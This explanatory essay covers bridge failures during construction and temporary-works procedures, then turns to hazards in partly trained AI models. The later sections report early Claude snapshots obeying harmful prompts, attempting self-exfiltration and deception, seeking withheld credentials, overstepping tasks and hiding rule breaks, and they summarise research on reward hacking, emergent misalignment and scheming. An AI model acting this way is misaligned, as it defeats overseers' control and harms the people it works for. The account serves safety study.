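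The stages of construction still matter when the design is at fault. At Quebec and Miami, the unfinished structure bent or cracked under its own weight before it fell, so construction worked as an unplanned test of the design, but the engineers explained away the results. At Quebec, Arthur Birks, the contractor's engineer on site, trusted the calculations so much that he tried to persuade his colleagues that the chord had always been bent. In Miami, the designers decided that the cracks were harmless based on the same mistaken understanding of the joint that they had used in the design. In both cases, the people judging the damage relied on the analysis that the damage gave them reason to doubt.

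### How often bridges fail during construction

Four famous collapses cannot show how common such failures are, because they are famous partly for their death tolls or the inquiries that followed. But they are part of a wider pattern among steel box girders. Between November 1969 and November 1971, such bridges also failed during construction in Vienna and near Koblenz in Germany, where 12 people died, according to the Institution of Structural Engineers. That makes four serious failures in about two years, at a time when engineers did not fully understand the methods they were using to build box girders. Applying that rate to other bridges or periods would be a mistake.

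Bridgeforum's *Bridge Failure Database* assigns each collapse a phase and a cause, so readers can calculate what share happened during construction. But that share depends on which failures the compilers heard about, and they are more likely to hear about a deadly collapse over a city road than a small bridge washed away in a remote valley. It also depends on what they count as a failure. The Vienna bridge buckled badly but stayed up, so a list of collapses might leave it out.

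Even entries for well-known collapses can be unreliable. Bridgeforum lists no injuries at Milford Haven, where Grace's Guide records five. It also describes the method as an incremental launch, in which builders push a girder out from one end, but the bridge was built by free cantilevering. It gives the cause as "limited knowledge", which does not distinguish a bad erection method from a bad design.

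Even a reliable figure for the share of failures that happen during construction would not measure the risk of that period, because bridges spend far longer in use than under construction. Suppose that a typical bridge takes two years to build and then stands for 98, and that 10% of failures happen during construction. Each year of construction would then account for 5% of failures and each year in service for about 0.9%, so the yearly risk would be more than five times as high during construction.

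## How engineers design and check temporary works

If a year of construction is riskier than a year of service, engineers need to examine construction separately. They calculate the loads at each erection stage and whether the unfinished structure can carry them. They also use procedures to ensure that someone does these calculations and checks them, and that the crew builds what the engineers intended.

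Both apply to the structure itself and to its temporary works. *The management of temporary works in the construction industry* (2010), a guide for inspectors at Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), takes its definition from British Standard BS 5975. Temporary works are the parts of a project that make it possible to build the permanent structure, or that protect it, support it or give workers access to it. They include props, scaffolding, falsework, trench supports and crane foundations. Some stay in place, such as a crane platform that becomes the base of a road. HSE's *Temporary works (TW) FAQs* warns against the common assumption that temporary works matter less because they stand for only a short while.

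### One beam, built in two ways

A beam on three supports shows why each stage needs its own calculation. It has two equal spans, each L metres long, and carries a uniform load of w per metre. Engineers need to know the bending moment, the turning effect of the loads at a point along the beam, because the beam has to resist it at every point. Between supports, the moment makes the beam sag and stretches its underside.

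Suppose the builders put up one span at a time. Each span is then a separate beam on two supports, and each support pushes up with half the span's load, wL/2. The moment is greatest halfway along. There, the push from the support acts at a distance of L/2. The load between the support and the middle of the span, also wL/2, acts the other way at an average distance of L/4. The moment is therefore

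(wL/2)(L/2) − (wL/2)(L/4) = wL²/8

The finished beam is continuous over the middle support, so each span restrains the other. To find the forces, imagine taking the middle support away. The centre of the beam, now 2L long between supports, would sink by 5wL⁴/24EI, where EI measures the beam's stiffness. An upward force R at the centre would lift it by RL³/6EI. The real support keeps the centre level, so these two movements must be equal, which makes R equal to 5wL/4. The outer supports share the remaining 3wL/4 and carry 3wL/8 each. At a distance x from an outer support, the moment is

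3wLx/8 − wx²/2

The greatest sagging moment is 9wL²/128, at x = 3L/8. A span standing alone has to resist wL²/8, about 78% more. With 20-metre spans and a load of 10 kilonewtons per metre (about a tonne per metre), the finished beam has to resist 281 kilonewton-metres and the separate span 500.

Whether the difference is dangerous depends on the beam. Over the middle support, the finished beam bends the other way, with a moment of wL²/8. A steel beam with the same cross-section throughout must be strong enough to resist that moment, so it would also hold with each span standing alone. But concrete is weak in tension, so designers put steel bars near the bottom of a concrete beam where it sags and near the top where it bends the other way. Suppose they provide enough bottom steel to resist 400 kilonewton-metres. The finished beam then has 42% more sagging strength than it needs, but a span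 standing alone under the same load would fail.

The designers could add more bottom steel than the finished beam needs, or the contractor could prop both spans from below until they are joined. The props are temporary works, and removing them is another stage that needs checking.

### Forces that stay in the finished structure

Spans keep the moments already in them when they are joined. If builders make the joint over the middle support after each span has begun to carry its own weight, the spans have already sagged, and the joint connects them in that shape. The beam's own weight therefore still produces a moment of wL²/8 in each span and none over the middle support. Engineers call the resulting stresses "locked in". Only later loads, such as road surfacing and traffic, act on a continuous beam.

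If the later load is also w per metre, the finished beam carries 2w per metre whichever way the contractor builds it. The moments still differ:

| | Spans joined before they carry their own weight | Spans joined afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest sagging moment | 0.141wL² | 0.191wL² |
| Moment over the middle support | 0.250wL² | 0.125wL² |

An engineer who analysed the finished drawing as a continuous beam would get the first column of figures. If the contractor joined the spans after placing them, the sagging moment would be 36% greater than the engineer had allowed for, and would stay that way after construction ended. In concrete, the difference shrinks over the years because the material slowly deforms under load, which shifts some of the moment towards the middle support, but it doesn't usually disappear.

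So engineers may need to know the construction sequence even to check the finished structure. Two beams can match the same drawing and carry the same load, yet have different reserves of strength because they were built in a different order. This does not show whether a finished AI model also depends on the order of its training.

Formichi explains that under EN 1991-1-6, the European standard for loads during construction, engineers have to model loads from partly assembled structures according to the planned sequence, including effects that act in the opposite direction to those in the finished structure. If the contractor revises the sequence, the engineers have to revise the situations they check. At West Gate, placing the concrete blocks and removing the bolts were both revisions to the sequence.

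### Setting the loads for a short stage

The standard recommends values for the loads that arise during construction. Engineers allow 1 kilonewton per square metre (roughly the weight of 100 kilograms) for workers with hand tools, and at least half as much for equipment such as formwork and scaffolding. On bridges, they add stored materials, including a concentrated load of at least 100 kilonewtons (about ten tonnes) that workers might place in an unfavourable position. They also consider accidents such as a falling skip of concrete, for which the standard suggests doubling the load to allow for the impact.

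Setting a value for weather is harder, because the worst storm in three months will probably be milder than the worst in 50 years. Engineers describe weather by its return period. In any given year, the wind has about a one-in-50 chance of exceeding its 50-year value. The 2005 edition of the standard, which BSI publishes in Britain, recommends return periods based on how long a stage lasts, though countries can set their own.

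If T is the return period and d is the length of the stage in years, the chance P that the weather exceeds the design value during the stage is

P = 1 − (1 − 1/T)^d

For a three-month stage with a five-year return period, this is 1 − 0.8^0.25, or about 5.4%. The last column gives the same calculation for the longest stage in each row, or for two years where there is no upper limit.

| Planned length of stage | Return period | Chance of worse weather during the stage |
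|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 days | 2 years | 0.6% |
| Over 3 days, up to 3 months | 5 years | 5.4% |
| Over 3 months, up to 1 year | 10 years | 10% |
| Over 1 year | 50 years | 4% over two years |

The formula treats the danger as constant over the year, so it understates the risk of a stage that falls in the stormy season. Weather worse than the design value won't necessarily bring the structure down, because engineers apply safety factors to the loads and material strengths.

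Using a shorter return period can substantially reduce the design load. By the formula Formichi gives for snow, the five-year load is about 75% of the 50-year load where the heaviest snow varies little from year to year, and about 56% where it varies a lot. The standard also recommends a minimum wind speed of 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) for stages of up to three months, so engineers can't assume near-calm weather just because a stage is short.

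These allowances depend on the stage ending on time. Under the standard, engineers should assume a duration at least as long as the one they expect, but projects can run late. If a three-month stage lasts a year, the chance of exceeding its design weather rises from 5.4% to 20%. Risk also accumulates across short stages. Four consecutive three-month stages, each designed for five-year weather, have a 20% chance of exceeding it at least once, compared with 10% for a single year-long stage designed for ten-year weather. A project can therefore carry more risk than its planners realise even if every stage meets the standard.

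Very short stages are different because the crew can choose the day. The Danish Authority of Social Services and Housing's *EN 1991-1-6 DK NA* (2007) replaces the recommended table and bases the loads for stages of up to five days on reliable weather forecasts. In March 2026, BSI published a new edition of the European standard that updates how it treats weather loads, but the 2005 edition remains the default in Britain until 30 March 2028.

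### Merrison, Bragg and BS 5975

Engineers could analyse continuous beams long before the bridge collapses of 1970. They knew less about the thin plates in box girders, and this was the main technical problem facing the Merrison Committee. The committee issued an interim report in June 1971, according to the Institution of Structural Engineers.

The inquiry began after bridges collapsed during construction, but its interim rules soon affected finished bridges too. After considering the rules, the government partly closed 42 bridges and delayed the construction of 61 others, according to Hansard (1971), the official record of Parliament. The minister described the risk to bridges in service as slight. By December 1972, 56 bridges were fully open, but 19 still had traffic restrictions until strengthening work was complete (Hansard, 1972).

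Falsework was more of a management problem. In the 1960s and early 1970s, Britain was building motorways quickly, and the falsework under several bridges collapsed. *10 years of the Temporary Works Forum* (Hewlett and Carpenter, 2020) reports that one collapse, at Birling Road in March 1971, killed a man and injured many others. The government asked a committee under Stephen Bragg to investigate, and the committee's final report appeared in 1975.

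Bragg's report made 27 principal recommendations. One of the two best known, according to Soane (2017) in *Temporary works failures*, was that a single person, the temporary works coordinator, should be responsible for making sure that all the procedures and checks take place.

The other was a rule about sideways forces. A prop can hold a heavy load if it stands upright and the load presses straight down, but small errors in position can make a whole frame of props lean. Bragg wanted designers to add 1% of the vertical load to the sideways forces they had calculated, and to use 3% of the vertical load if that was greater. Falsework under 200 tonnes of concrete would have to resist a sideways force of at least six tonnes, even if the designer could identify no source for it. BS 5975 lowered the 3% to 2.5%, which reduces the minimum in this example to five tonnes.

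The first edition of BS 5975 (1982) covered only falsework and called the responsible person a "falsework co-ordinator". The 2008 edition extended the procedures to all temporary works and restored Bragg's title. By then, main contractors had handed much of the work to subcontractors, and specialist suppliers designed many of the supports. BSI's *Code of practice for temporary works procedures and the permissible stress design* (2019) added procedures for clients and designers, and made clear that the main contractor's coordinator keeps overall responsibility even when other firms appoint their own coordinators.

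The first part of the 2024 edition, BSI's *Management procedures for the control of temporary works* (2024), covers procedures, and the second covers falsework design. BSI planned only minor editorial changes to the procedures, so the main revision was to the technical rules.

### From the design brief to the permit to remove

HSE's guide describes the procedure as it stood in the 2008 edition. A contractor may have to prop a new concrete floor while workers cast the one above it, as at Skyline Plaza.

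The contractor appoints a coordinator with the authority to stop the work. The coordinator makes sure that someone competent designs, checks and inspects the props, but doesn't usually design them. HSE advises contractors to look for relevant experience first, then formal training, then professional qualifications. A register lists each item of temporary works on the site, with its designer, checker and permit dates.

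The next step is the design brief, which sets out the information the designer will rely on. For these props, it would include the weight of both floors, the expected strength of the young concrete, what the props will stand on, and the order in which the contractor plans to pour concrete and remove supports. A designer who wants to change the brief has to go back to the coordinator.

The designer then produces calculations and drawings about as rigorous as those for the permanent structure. Soane notes that temporary works often receive their full load soon after installation, whereas many permanent structures rarely do. If a designer underestimates the load on a set of props, the error may show on the day the concrete is poured.

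Before anyone puts up the props, someone else checks the design. This check covers the basic concept, the strength and stability of the props, and whether the design follows the brief. The more complex or unusual the design, the more independent the checker has to be:

| Category | Type of design | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A standard solution with existing calculations, such as a basic scaffold | Another member of the site or design team |
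| 1 | A simple design, such as propping an opening in a single-storey brick wall | Another member of the design team |
| 2 | A more complex design, such as an excavation or a foundation | Someone who took no part in the design and whom the designer did not consult |
| 3 | A complex or innovative design, including complicated construction sequences | Another organisation |

A Category 0 check covers only whether site conditions suit the standard solution, because someone has already calculated and checked the solution itself. In addition to the design check category, the 2019 edition gives a separate grade to the risk of putting the design into practice. This makes sense because a design can be easy to calculate but dangerous to erect.

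An independent check can still miss stages of construction. Louis Berger, which reviewed the Miami footbridge, was a separate company, but its engineer did not analyse the construction stages. A checker who compares a design with its brief may also miss a stage that the brief leaves out. According to Soane, Germany's official "Proof Engineer" has to approve all stages of construction, including temporary works, while approval under Britain's building regulations doesn't cover temporary works.

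Once the props are up, someone compares them with the drawings. If they match, the coordinator can issue a permit to load, and workers can pour the concrete. Removing the props requires a second permit. HSE calls it a "permit to dismantle", while *Temporary works companion content*, from Britain's construction training body, CITB, calls it a "permit to unload". Before it is issued, someone has to confirm that the permanent structure is strong enough to stand without the props. At Skyline Plaza, the young concrete was well short of the strength it needed, so anyone who checked it properly would have refused the permit.

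Each permit creates a hold point, where work must stop until a named person confirms that stated conditions are met. The permit to load protects the props from a load they cannot carry, and the permit to dismantle does the same for the new floor.

Contractors must by law avoid unacceptable risk to workers and the public, but they do not have to follow BS 5975, and on a simple job they may not need a coordinator at all. HSE inspectors still judge sites against the standard. If a site has complex temporary works and no effective procedure, an inspector can stop the work even when the props are standing and nothing looks wrong.

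### Did the procedures reduce failures?

When the government published Bragg's interim report in April 1974, it said the recommendations should greatly reduce the risk of falsework failures if the industry applied them (Hansard, 1974). To test that prediction, researchers would need to compare the failure rates of temporary structures before and after the reforms. The case that the reforms worked rests mainly on engineers' experience rather than on such a comparison.

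Hewlett and Carpenter report that very few temporary works failed in the 30 years to 2009, and that collapses on the scale of the 1970s have not returned. Both held senior posts in the Temporary Works Forum, an industry body they helped to found in 2009, so they have long experience and some stake in the answer. They concede that an absence of collapses doesn't prove what prevented them. Over the same period, factory-made support systems also replaced most of the frames that crews used to assemble from scaffold tube. And if contractors built fewer motorway bridges after the boom, fewer would have collapsed whatever procedures they followed.

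Bragg's rule on sideways forces is the most likely to have prevented collapses, because it makes falsework stronger in the direction in which frames of props tend to fail. But the rule only works if people follow it. Research for HSE in 2001 found that designers rarely considered wind, that people on site often ignored or misunderstood the designer's assumptions about what held the falsework upright, and that there was too little checking. Soane, who then ran a British body that collects reports of structural failures, wrote in 2017 that many failures still showed the weaknesses in coordination and sideways stability that Bragg had identified.

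About half of the failures in the reports that Soane cites happened during construction, so construction failures remain common compared with failures in service. This proportion doesn't show whether the total has risen or fallen since 1975, but serious accidents have continued. In Great Yarmouth in 2011, four workers died when a cage of reinforcing steel collapsed, one of several such collapses between 2011 and 2016.

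Another criticism is that the procedure can turn into paperwork. Hewlett and Carpenter describe how firms kept up the management system while the engineers who remembered the collapses retired. Their successors filled in the same forms with less sense of what the forms were meant to prevent. Soane makes a similar complaint about method statements, which describe how a crew will carry out a job. He argues that they are there for the crew to follow, not to protect the company afterwards.

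The forms are still useful because they show a new coordinator what to ask and record who approved what. CITB publishes blank permits alongside completed examples, which is a sensible way to teach people how much detail to provide. But a coordinator can copy an example without going to look at the props. A permit to dismantle at Skyline Plaza would have prevented the collapse only if the person signing it had found out how strong the concrete was that afternoon.

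## Hazards in partly trained models

A model does not become steadily safer during training. It can become more capable before its developer has finished teaching it what to avoid, and training that improves one kind of behaviour can make another worse. Early versions of two Anthropic models caused more trouble than the final ones, and experiments on other models help explain when this happens.

### The dataset missing from Claude Opus 4

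Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and reported in its system card that the most worrying findings concerned harmful system prompts, which early snapshots would often obey. When a prompt told them to act as a shopping assistant for simulated black markets, they placed orders for fentanyl and stolen identity information, and tried hard to find weapons-grade nuclear material. Other prompts told the model to help sell sham medical products through an advice app. Early snapshots complied with these in almost every case, while the final model did so about as rarely as older Claude models.

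While looking for the cause, Anthropic found that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that included harmful system prompts. Anthropic put the dataset back, but doubts that the omission was the sole cause, because solving the problem also took several other changes to the fine-tuning.

Anthropic had also hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In some tests the snapshot tried to write self-spreading programs, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Apollo still advised Anthropic against deploying the model "either internally or externally".

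This snapshot's worst known fault was obeying harmful prompts, and most of Apollo's prompts told the model to pursue a goal at any cost. Anthropic believes this fault explains most, but not all, of Apollo's results. That is plausible, but testers who keep running into an obvious fault can also miss a subtler one because they have less time to look for it.

Anthropic did not have results from the same tests on the final model. It judged from similar scenarios that the final version behaved roughly like other models already in use. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that the company had not hired Apollo again, which is a fair criticism. The evidence that Opus 4 improved is strong for harmful system prompts, where Anthropic tested both early and final versions, but weaker for deception, where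 Apollo tested only the early one.

Some early snapshots took on the character of a deceptive AI from one of Anthropic's own published experiments, because about 150,000 transcripts from that research had ended up in the pre-training data without the instructions that explained the fictional setting. Anthropic largely removed this behaviour with a further dataset. The goals described in the earliest snapshots' outputs also ranged from silly to malicious and changed from one conversation to the next. This inconsistency makes a model unpredictable but also less likely to carry out a long plan.

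If a scenario led Opus 4 to believe that it had already begun copying itself off Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue. Ordinary training did little to discourage this, and Anthropic addressed it only very late, so the behaviour was still largely present in the released model. Testing the final version could reveal this fault, but not how readily the early snapshots had obeyed harmful prompts.

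### Incidents with early versions of Claude Mythos Preview

The Opus 4 snapshots misbehaved in tests, while early versions of Claude Mythos Preview misbehaved when Anthropic's employees used them for real work. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal deployment. Nearly all of them, including all the most severe, involved versions earlier than the one Anthropic gave to partners.

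The models generally took reckless shortcuts on difficult tasks. They looked for credentials and permissions that Anthropic had withheld, and sometimes obtained them. One version published internal technical material against the user's wishes. Another, asked to stop a single job, shut down similar jobs belonging to other employees. In rare cases a model broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic is fairly confident that the models were trying to complete their assigned tasks, and it found no sign of a hidden goal behind the incidents.

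Anthropic says it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first deployed them internally, despite a 24-hour review beforehand. It had seen some loosely similar reward hacking during training but could not tell how that would carry over to real use. Its automated audits also struggled to imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the problems occurred.

The incidents were rare relative to use. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002%. At the first rate, a million outputs could still include almost 100 attempts.

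A count of incidents also depends on how much each version was used, so the concentration among early versions doesn't by itself prove that the final one is safer. Anthropic changed the training several times with these behaviours in mind, and found no clear cover-ups by the final version. But its monitoring had found cover-ups by the early versions in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool. If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each transcript, the chance of seeing none in n independent transcripts is

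(1 − p)^n

If p is one in a million, this falls to 5% only when n reaches about three million. Anthropic would need roughly that many clean transcripts from the final model to be 95% confident that the model's rate was below one in a million, even with a monitor that never missed a case. Improvements in more common faults are much easier to confirm.

### Better behaved, but more dangerous

Anthropic attributes the added risk from early Mythos Preview to the model's greater capability and the new uses this made possible. Its tests suggest that the early model was not a badly behaved one that later training fixed. On every assessment that isolated a model's propensities, meaning how inclined it is to do something harmful when it has the chance, all the versions Anthropic used appeared to pose less risk than Claude Opus 4.6, an older model.

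Mythos Preview has been compared to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would because the guide leads harder climbs. The model could do more damage when it went wrong, and it solved problems in ways that users found harder to follow. Because it was usually reliable, staff gave it more access and checked on it less often.

A new model that misbehaves less often than the old one can still cause more harm. Suppose it misbehaves half as often per task, but staff give it three times as many tasks in which it could do damage, and each lapse causes twice as much harm. The expected harm is then 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 3 times that of the old model.

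Early Mythos Preview was more capable than Opus 4.6 and, by Anthropic's measures, better behaved, but it lacked what Anthropic calls "some of our most effective training interventions", which the final version had. Because it combined the new capability with unfinished safety training, it was probably the most dangerous of the three models for the same task with the same access. This ranking is an inference from Anthropic's account, and it would not hold if the final model were used much more widely or with less supervision.

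In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, but higher than for its previous models. By August it had raised the rating to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the higher rating as an allowance for greater uncertainty. The August rating also covers a more capable internal model, so it is weak evidence about Mythos Preview in particular.

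Post-training affected different kinds of misbehaviour differently. Anthropic cut off transcripts of models misbehaving just before the misbehaviour, then had both the base model and the finished Mythos Preview continue them. The finished model cheated on tasks and did more than the user wanted more often than the base model, but deception and destructive actions were somewhat less common. The comparison is imperfect because the transcripts came from models that had already been through post-training, and the text before the cut may have made the base model more likely to misbehave. Still, the results suggest that the most dangerous point in training depends on the type of misbehaviour.

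### When narrow fine-tuning causes broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, it expressed willingness to kill people, although the training data contained nothing of the kind.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied when it appears. They fine-tuned 12 openly available models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and trained matching copies on secure code to separate the effect of the insecure examples from that of fine-tuning in general. They did this twice for each model, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the chance elements of training. At checkpoints during training, they gave the models 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about being betrayed by a trusted person,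 and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10.

Only two of the 12 models became significantly more misaligned in both runs, and each had more than 200 billion weights. Three others did so in one run. The table shows the last checkpoint at which each affected model was statistically indistinguishable from its secure-code copy.

| Model | Run | Last safe step, out of 40 | Share of the coding task learned by then |
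|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | First | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Second | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Second | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B | First | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | Second | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Second | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Second | 28 | 87% |

In the first DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the model behaved much like its secure-code copy until step 8, then deteriorated sharply. By that point it had learned most of the task, so a developer who watched only its coding scores would have seen little change. The timing can also differ between otherwise identical runs. Qwen3-235B was safe until step 24 in one run but only until step 12 in the other, so a developer can't assume that the next run will become unsafe at the same step as the last.

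Unlike with Opus 4, the earlier checkpoints here were safer. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore recommend stopping training early, which avoided the problem in five of the seven cases while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. Early stopping worked less well when they trained the models on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, much sooner than with insecure code, and none could keep 90% of its performance on the task without becoming misaligned. Bad medical advice is much closer than insecure code to the harm and deception that the test measures, so the models may have been unable to learn one without the other.

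Other experiments found a more gradual change. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that misalignment usually grew with the logarithm of the fall in training loss, a measure of the model's error on its training examples. If each halving of the loss adds the same amount of misalignment, a late fall from 0.2 to 0.1 adds as much as an early fall from 0.8 to 0.4. The late fall would barely show in task scores, which might explain why misalignment seems to appear suddenly after a model has learned its task. The two studies used different models and data, so this is only a possible explanation.

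*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports misalignment from narrow fine-tuning, but small differences in the training data changed the results considerably. Differences in response length largely explained why a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. After correcting for length, the researchers could make the model misaligned and realign it repeatedly. Measurements of the model's internal changes did not reliably coincide with the shifts in behaviour, so developers can't yet rely on them to detect when a checkpoint has gone wrong.

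### When a model learns to cheat

Developers rarely train a model on insecure code on purpose, but they do use RL, and faulty RL tasks can reward cheating. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. An honest solution would fail, but the model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected answers. The prompt hinted at these tricks. At intervals during the 24 training steps, they checked whether the model would also misbehave in other situations, for example by blackmailing someone to stop the installation of a monitor or by framing a colleague.

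Broad misbehaviour rose as the model began to reward hack. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, or in a control version of the task with the loopholes closed. The researchers largely prevented the rise by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, although the model still cheated. Another group that tried this method on other models found no measurable benefit, so it may not work on all models.

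Jose and Stastny then tried to protect the model in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. Before RL, the model expressed this view in a wide range of tests and defended it when challenged. After RL, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. It scored between 0.37 and 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents (higher is worse).

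A check before RL would have given mixed results. The model appeared to have adopted the intended belief, but it already did worse on the blackmail test. The belief tests did not show that the documents would make later training more harmful. A developer who approves a checkpoint knows how it behaves now but still has to test how the next round of training changes it.

Faults can also carry over from one training stage to the next. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) found that a model could learn reward hacking when as little as 1% of its fine-tuning examples contained it. The hacking then reappeared during RL, which strengthened it and spread it to other kinds of task.

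Safe behavior can also carry over from one training stage to the next. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes adding safety training before the usual post-training. The resulting models remained harder to manipulate into unsafe answers than the comparison models, even when later fine-tuning contained no safety examples. This suggests a way to make a mistake like the one with Opus 4 less serious, though the models in the RL part of the study had at most four billion weights, far fewer than frontier models.

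RL doesn't always make behaviour worse. In experiments at Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that improvements in alignment survived RL and alignment continued to improve during it. They attributed the blackmail seen in tests of the Claude 4 models mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tool use. This is compatible with Jose and Stastny's results, because their model became misaligned when the tasks rewarded cheating but not when the loopholes were closed.

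### Safety scores from one checkpoint to the next

Few studies publish safety scores for a series of checkpoints. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives five from an exploratory run in which the researchers removed a safety instruction from the training prompts:

| Training iteration | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses | 18.3% | 21.4% | 19.7% | 17.6% | 16.3% |

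Someone who compared only the first and last checkpoints would see a steady improvement of two percentage points and miss the peak at iteration 20, though that peak may be partly noise. Distinguishing 21.4% from 18.3% with the usual 95% confidence would take about 1,300 independent responses from each checkpoint, and more if the same prompts produced related answers. The run also had no matched comparison, so it cannot show that removing the instruction caused the rise.

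*SafeBranch* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to act safely in simulated physical environments, reports a similar pattern. With one training method, safety dipped at step 70, then peaked at step 90. But the researchers trained with one random seed and used only 32 tasks, so a different result on one task moves the score by about three percentage points. Together the two studies are enough to reject the assumption that safety must improve steadily, but not to estimate how often or how far it dips.

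### Keeping within limits at every update

RL can cause harm even if the final model turns out well, because the model may try harmful actions during training. Researchers call the task of avoiding that harm safe exploration. A simulated robot can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone, but a language model in training may have tools that reach real systems. During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found attempts to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and successful ones in about 0.01%, or about 100 per million episodes.

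In 2017, Joshua Achiam and colleagues at Berkeley introduced constrained policy optimisation, an influential early approach. A policy is the rule by which a model chooses its actions. Ordinary RL searches for the policy that earns the most reward. Constrained policy optimisation also estimates each policy's expected cost C, such as the number of times a robot enters a forbidden area, and is designed to keep C at or below a limit d after every training update.

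It did this by taking small steps. At each update, the algorithm used data from the current policy to estimate the cost of slightly different ones, and chose the most rewarding policy that appeared to stay within the limit. Because these estimates become less reliable as the policy changes, it also capped the size of the change at δ. The worst possible cost of the next policy is then

C ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

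Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future costs count, and ε measures how far the new policy's choices could alter the expected cost from any one situation. If ε stays the same, halving the possible overshoot requires cutting δ to a quarter, which slows training. The guarantee can also be very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the cost could exceed the limit by 140, which would make a limit of 25 almost meaningless. Actual overshoots are usually much smaller, but the formula does not rule out larger ones.

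In 2019, Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, compared several methods for training simulated robots within safety limits. Constrained policy optimisation often exceeded its limits because of the approximations it needed in practice. A simpler method did better by subtracting a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward and raising the penalty whenever that behaviour exceeded the limit. Josef Dai and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in 2023 in Safe RLHF. The penalty tends to reduce unsafe behaviour over a training run, but it often increases only after the model has exceeded the limit, so partly trained models may still be unsafe.

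Another approach, used in *BLOCK-EM* (2026), penalises changes to selected internal features previously linked to emergent misalignment. It worked for one pass over the training data, but the misalignment returned with further passes.

All of these methods need someone to define and measure what must not happen. A count of forbidden actions will miss any that the monitor doesn't detect. A limit on the average count can also permit rare but serious events. If each escape from a training environment counts as 1, the rate Anthropic saw gives an average of 0.0001 per episode, which would satisfy a limit of 0.001 even though a single escape could do real damage.

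For that reason, developers also try to improve the environments in which models are trained. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it delayed some large RL runs until their training environments met stricter safety and security requirements. In an assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misbehaviour, but that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

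## What a training run can show that the finished model cannot

Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview mattered mainly for what they did while employees used them. A training run can also provide evidence about the finished model. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outside experts examine the run, including its checkpoints, its training data and the developer's responses to warning signs.

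Apollo is concerned about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. It considers only models whose hidden aims stay fairly stable across conversations, not isolated lapses. Such a model might pass every test of the final version even if its hidden aims were visible in earlier checkpoints.

METR's argument was about harm that can happen before release, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) applies it to the Hugging Face incident. But the case for assessing training runs would hold even if no checkpoint ever harmed anyone.

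### The argument

The proposal rests on two premises:

1. If a model comes to pursue hidden aims, signs of them will probably be legible at some point in training.
2. Further training will probably make those signs fainter.

If both are true, tests of the final checkpoint can miss something that tests of earlier ones would show.

A longer version of the proposal puts the chance that both premises are true at somewhat above 50%. If the premises were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 71% for the pair to reach 50%. The estimate assumes that scheming arises, so it doesn't measure how likely scheming is. Apollo thinks the assessments would be worth establishing even if the argument were only plausible.

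### Would the signs appear during training?

The author expects that scheming, if it happens, will most likely come from RL on long, many-step tasks, which teaches a model to plan towards goals. On some tasks, a hidden aim would lower the model's reward, and the model could get more by behaving well for the sake of the reward. A model new to this idea would probably have to work through it in its chain of thought (the reasoning many models write out before answering), where assessors could read it.

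The best evidence comes from OpenAI's o3. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied part of the model's RL, before any safety training. They gave checkpoints a set of alignment tests and measured how often the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in such a test. The share rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks tested alignment. Broader remarks about grading and oversight also became more common, even where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning did not explain that broader increase.

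In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured models' related tendency to do whatever they believe their grader rewards. Apollo Research, where most of these researchers work, reports that RL increases this tendency.

These results show that a tendency can grow during training and leave written traces. But thinking about a grader is different from scheming, and Apollo acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments.

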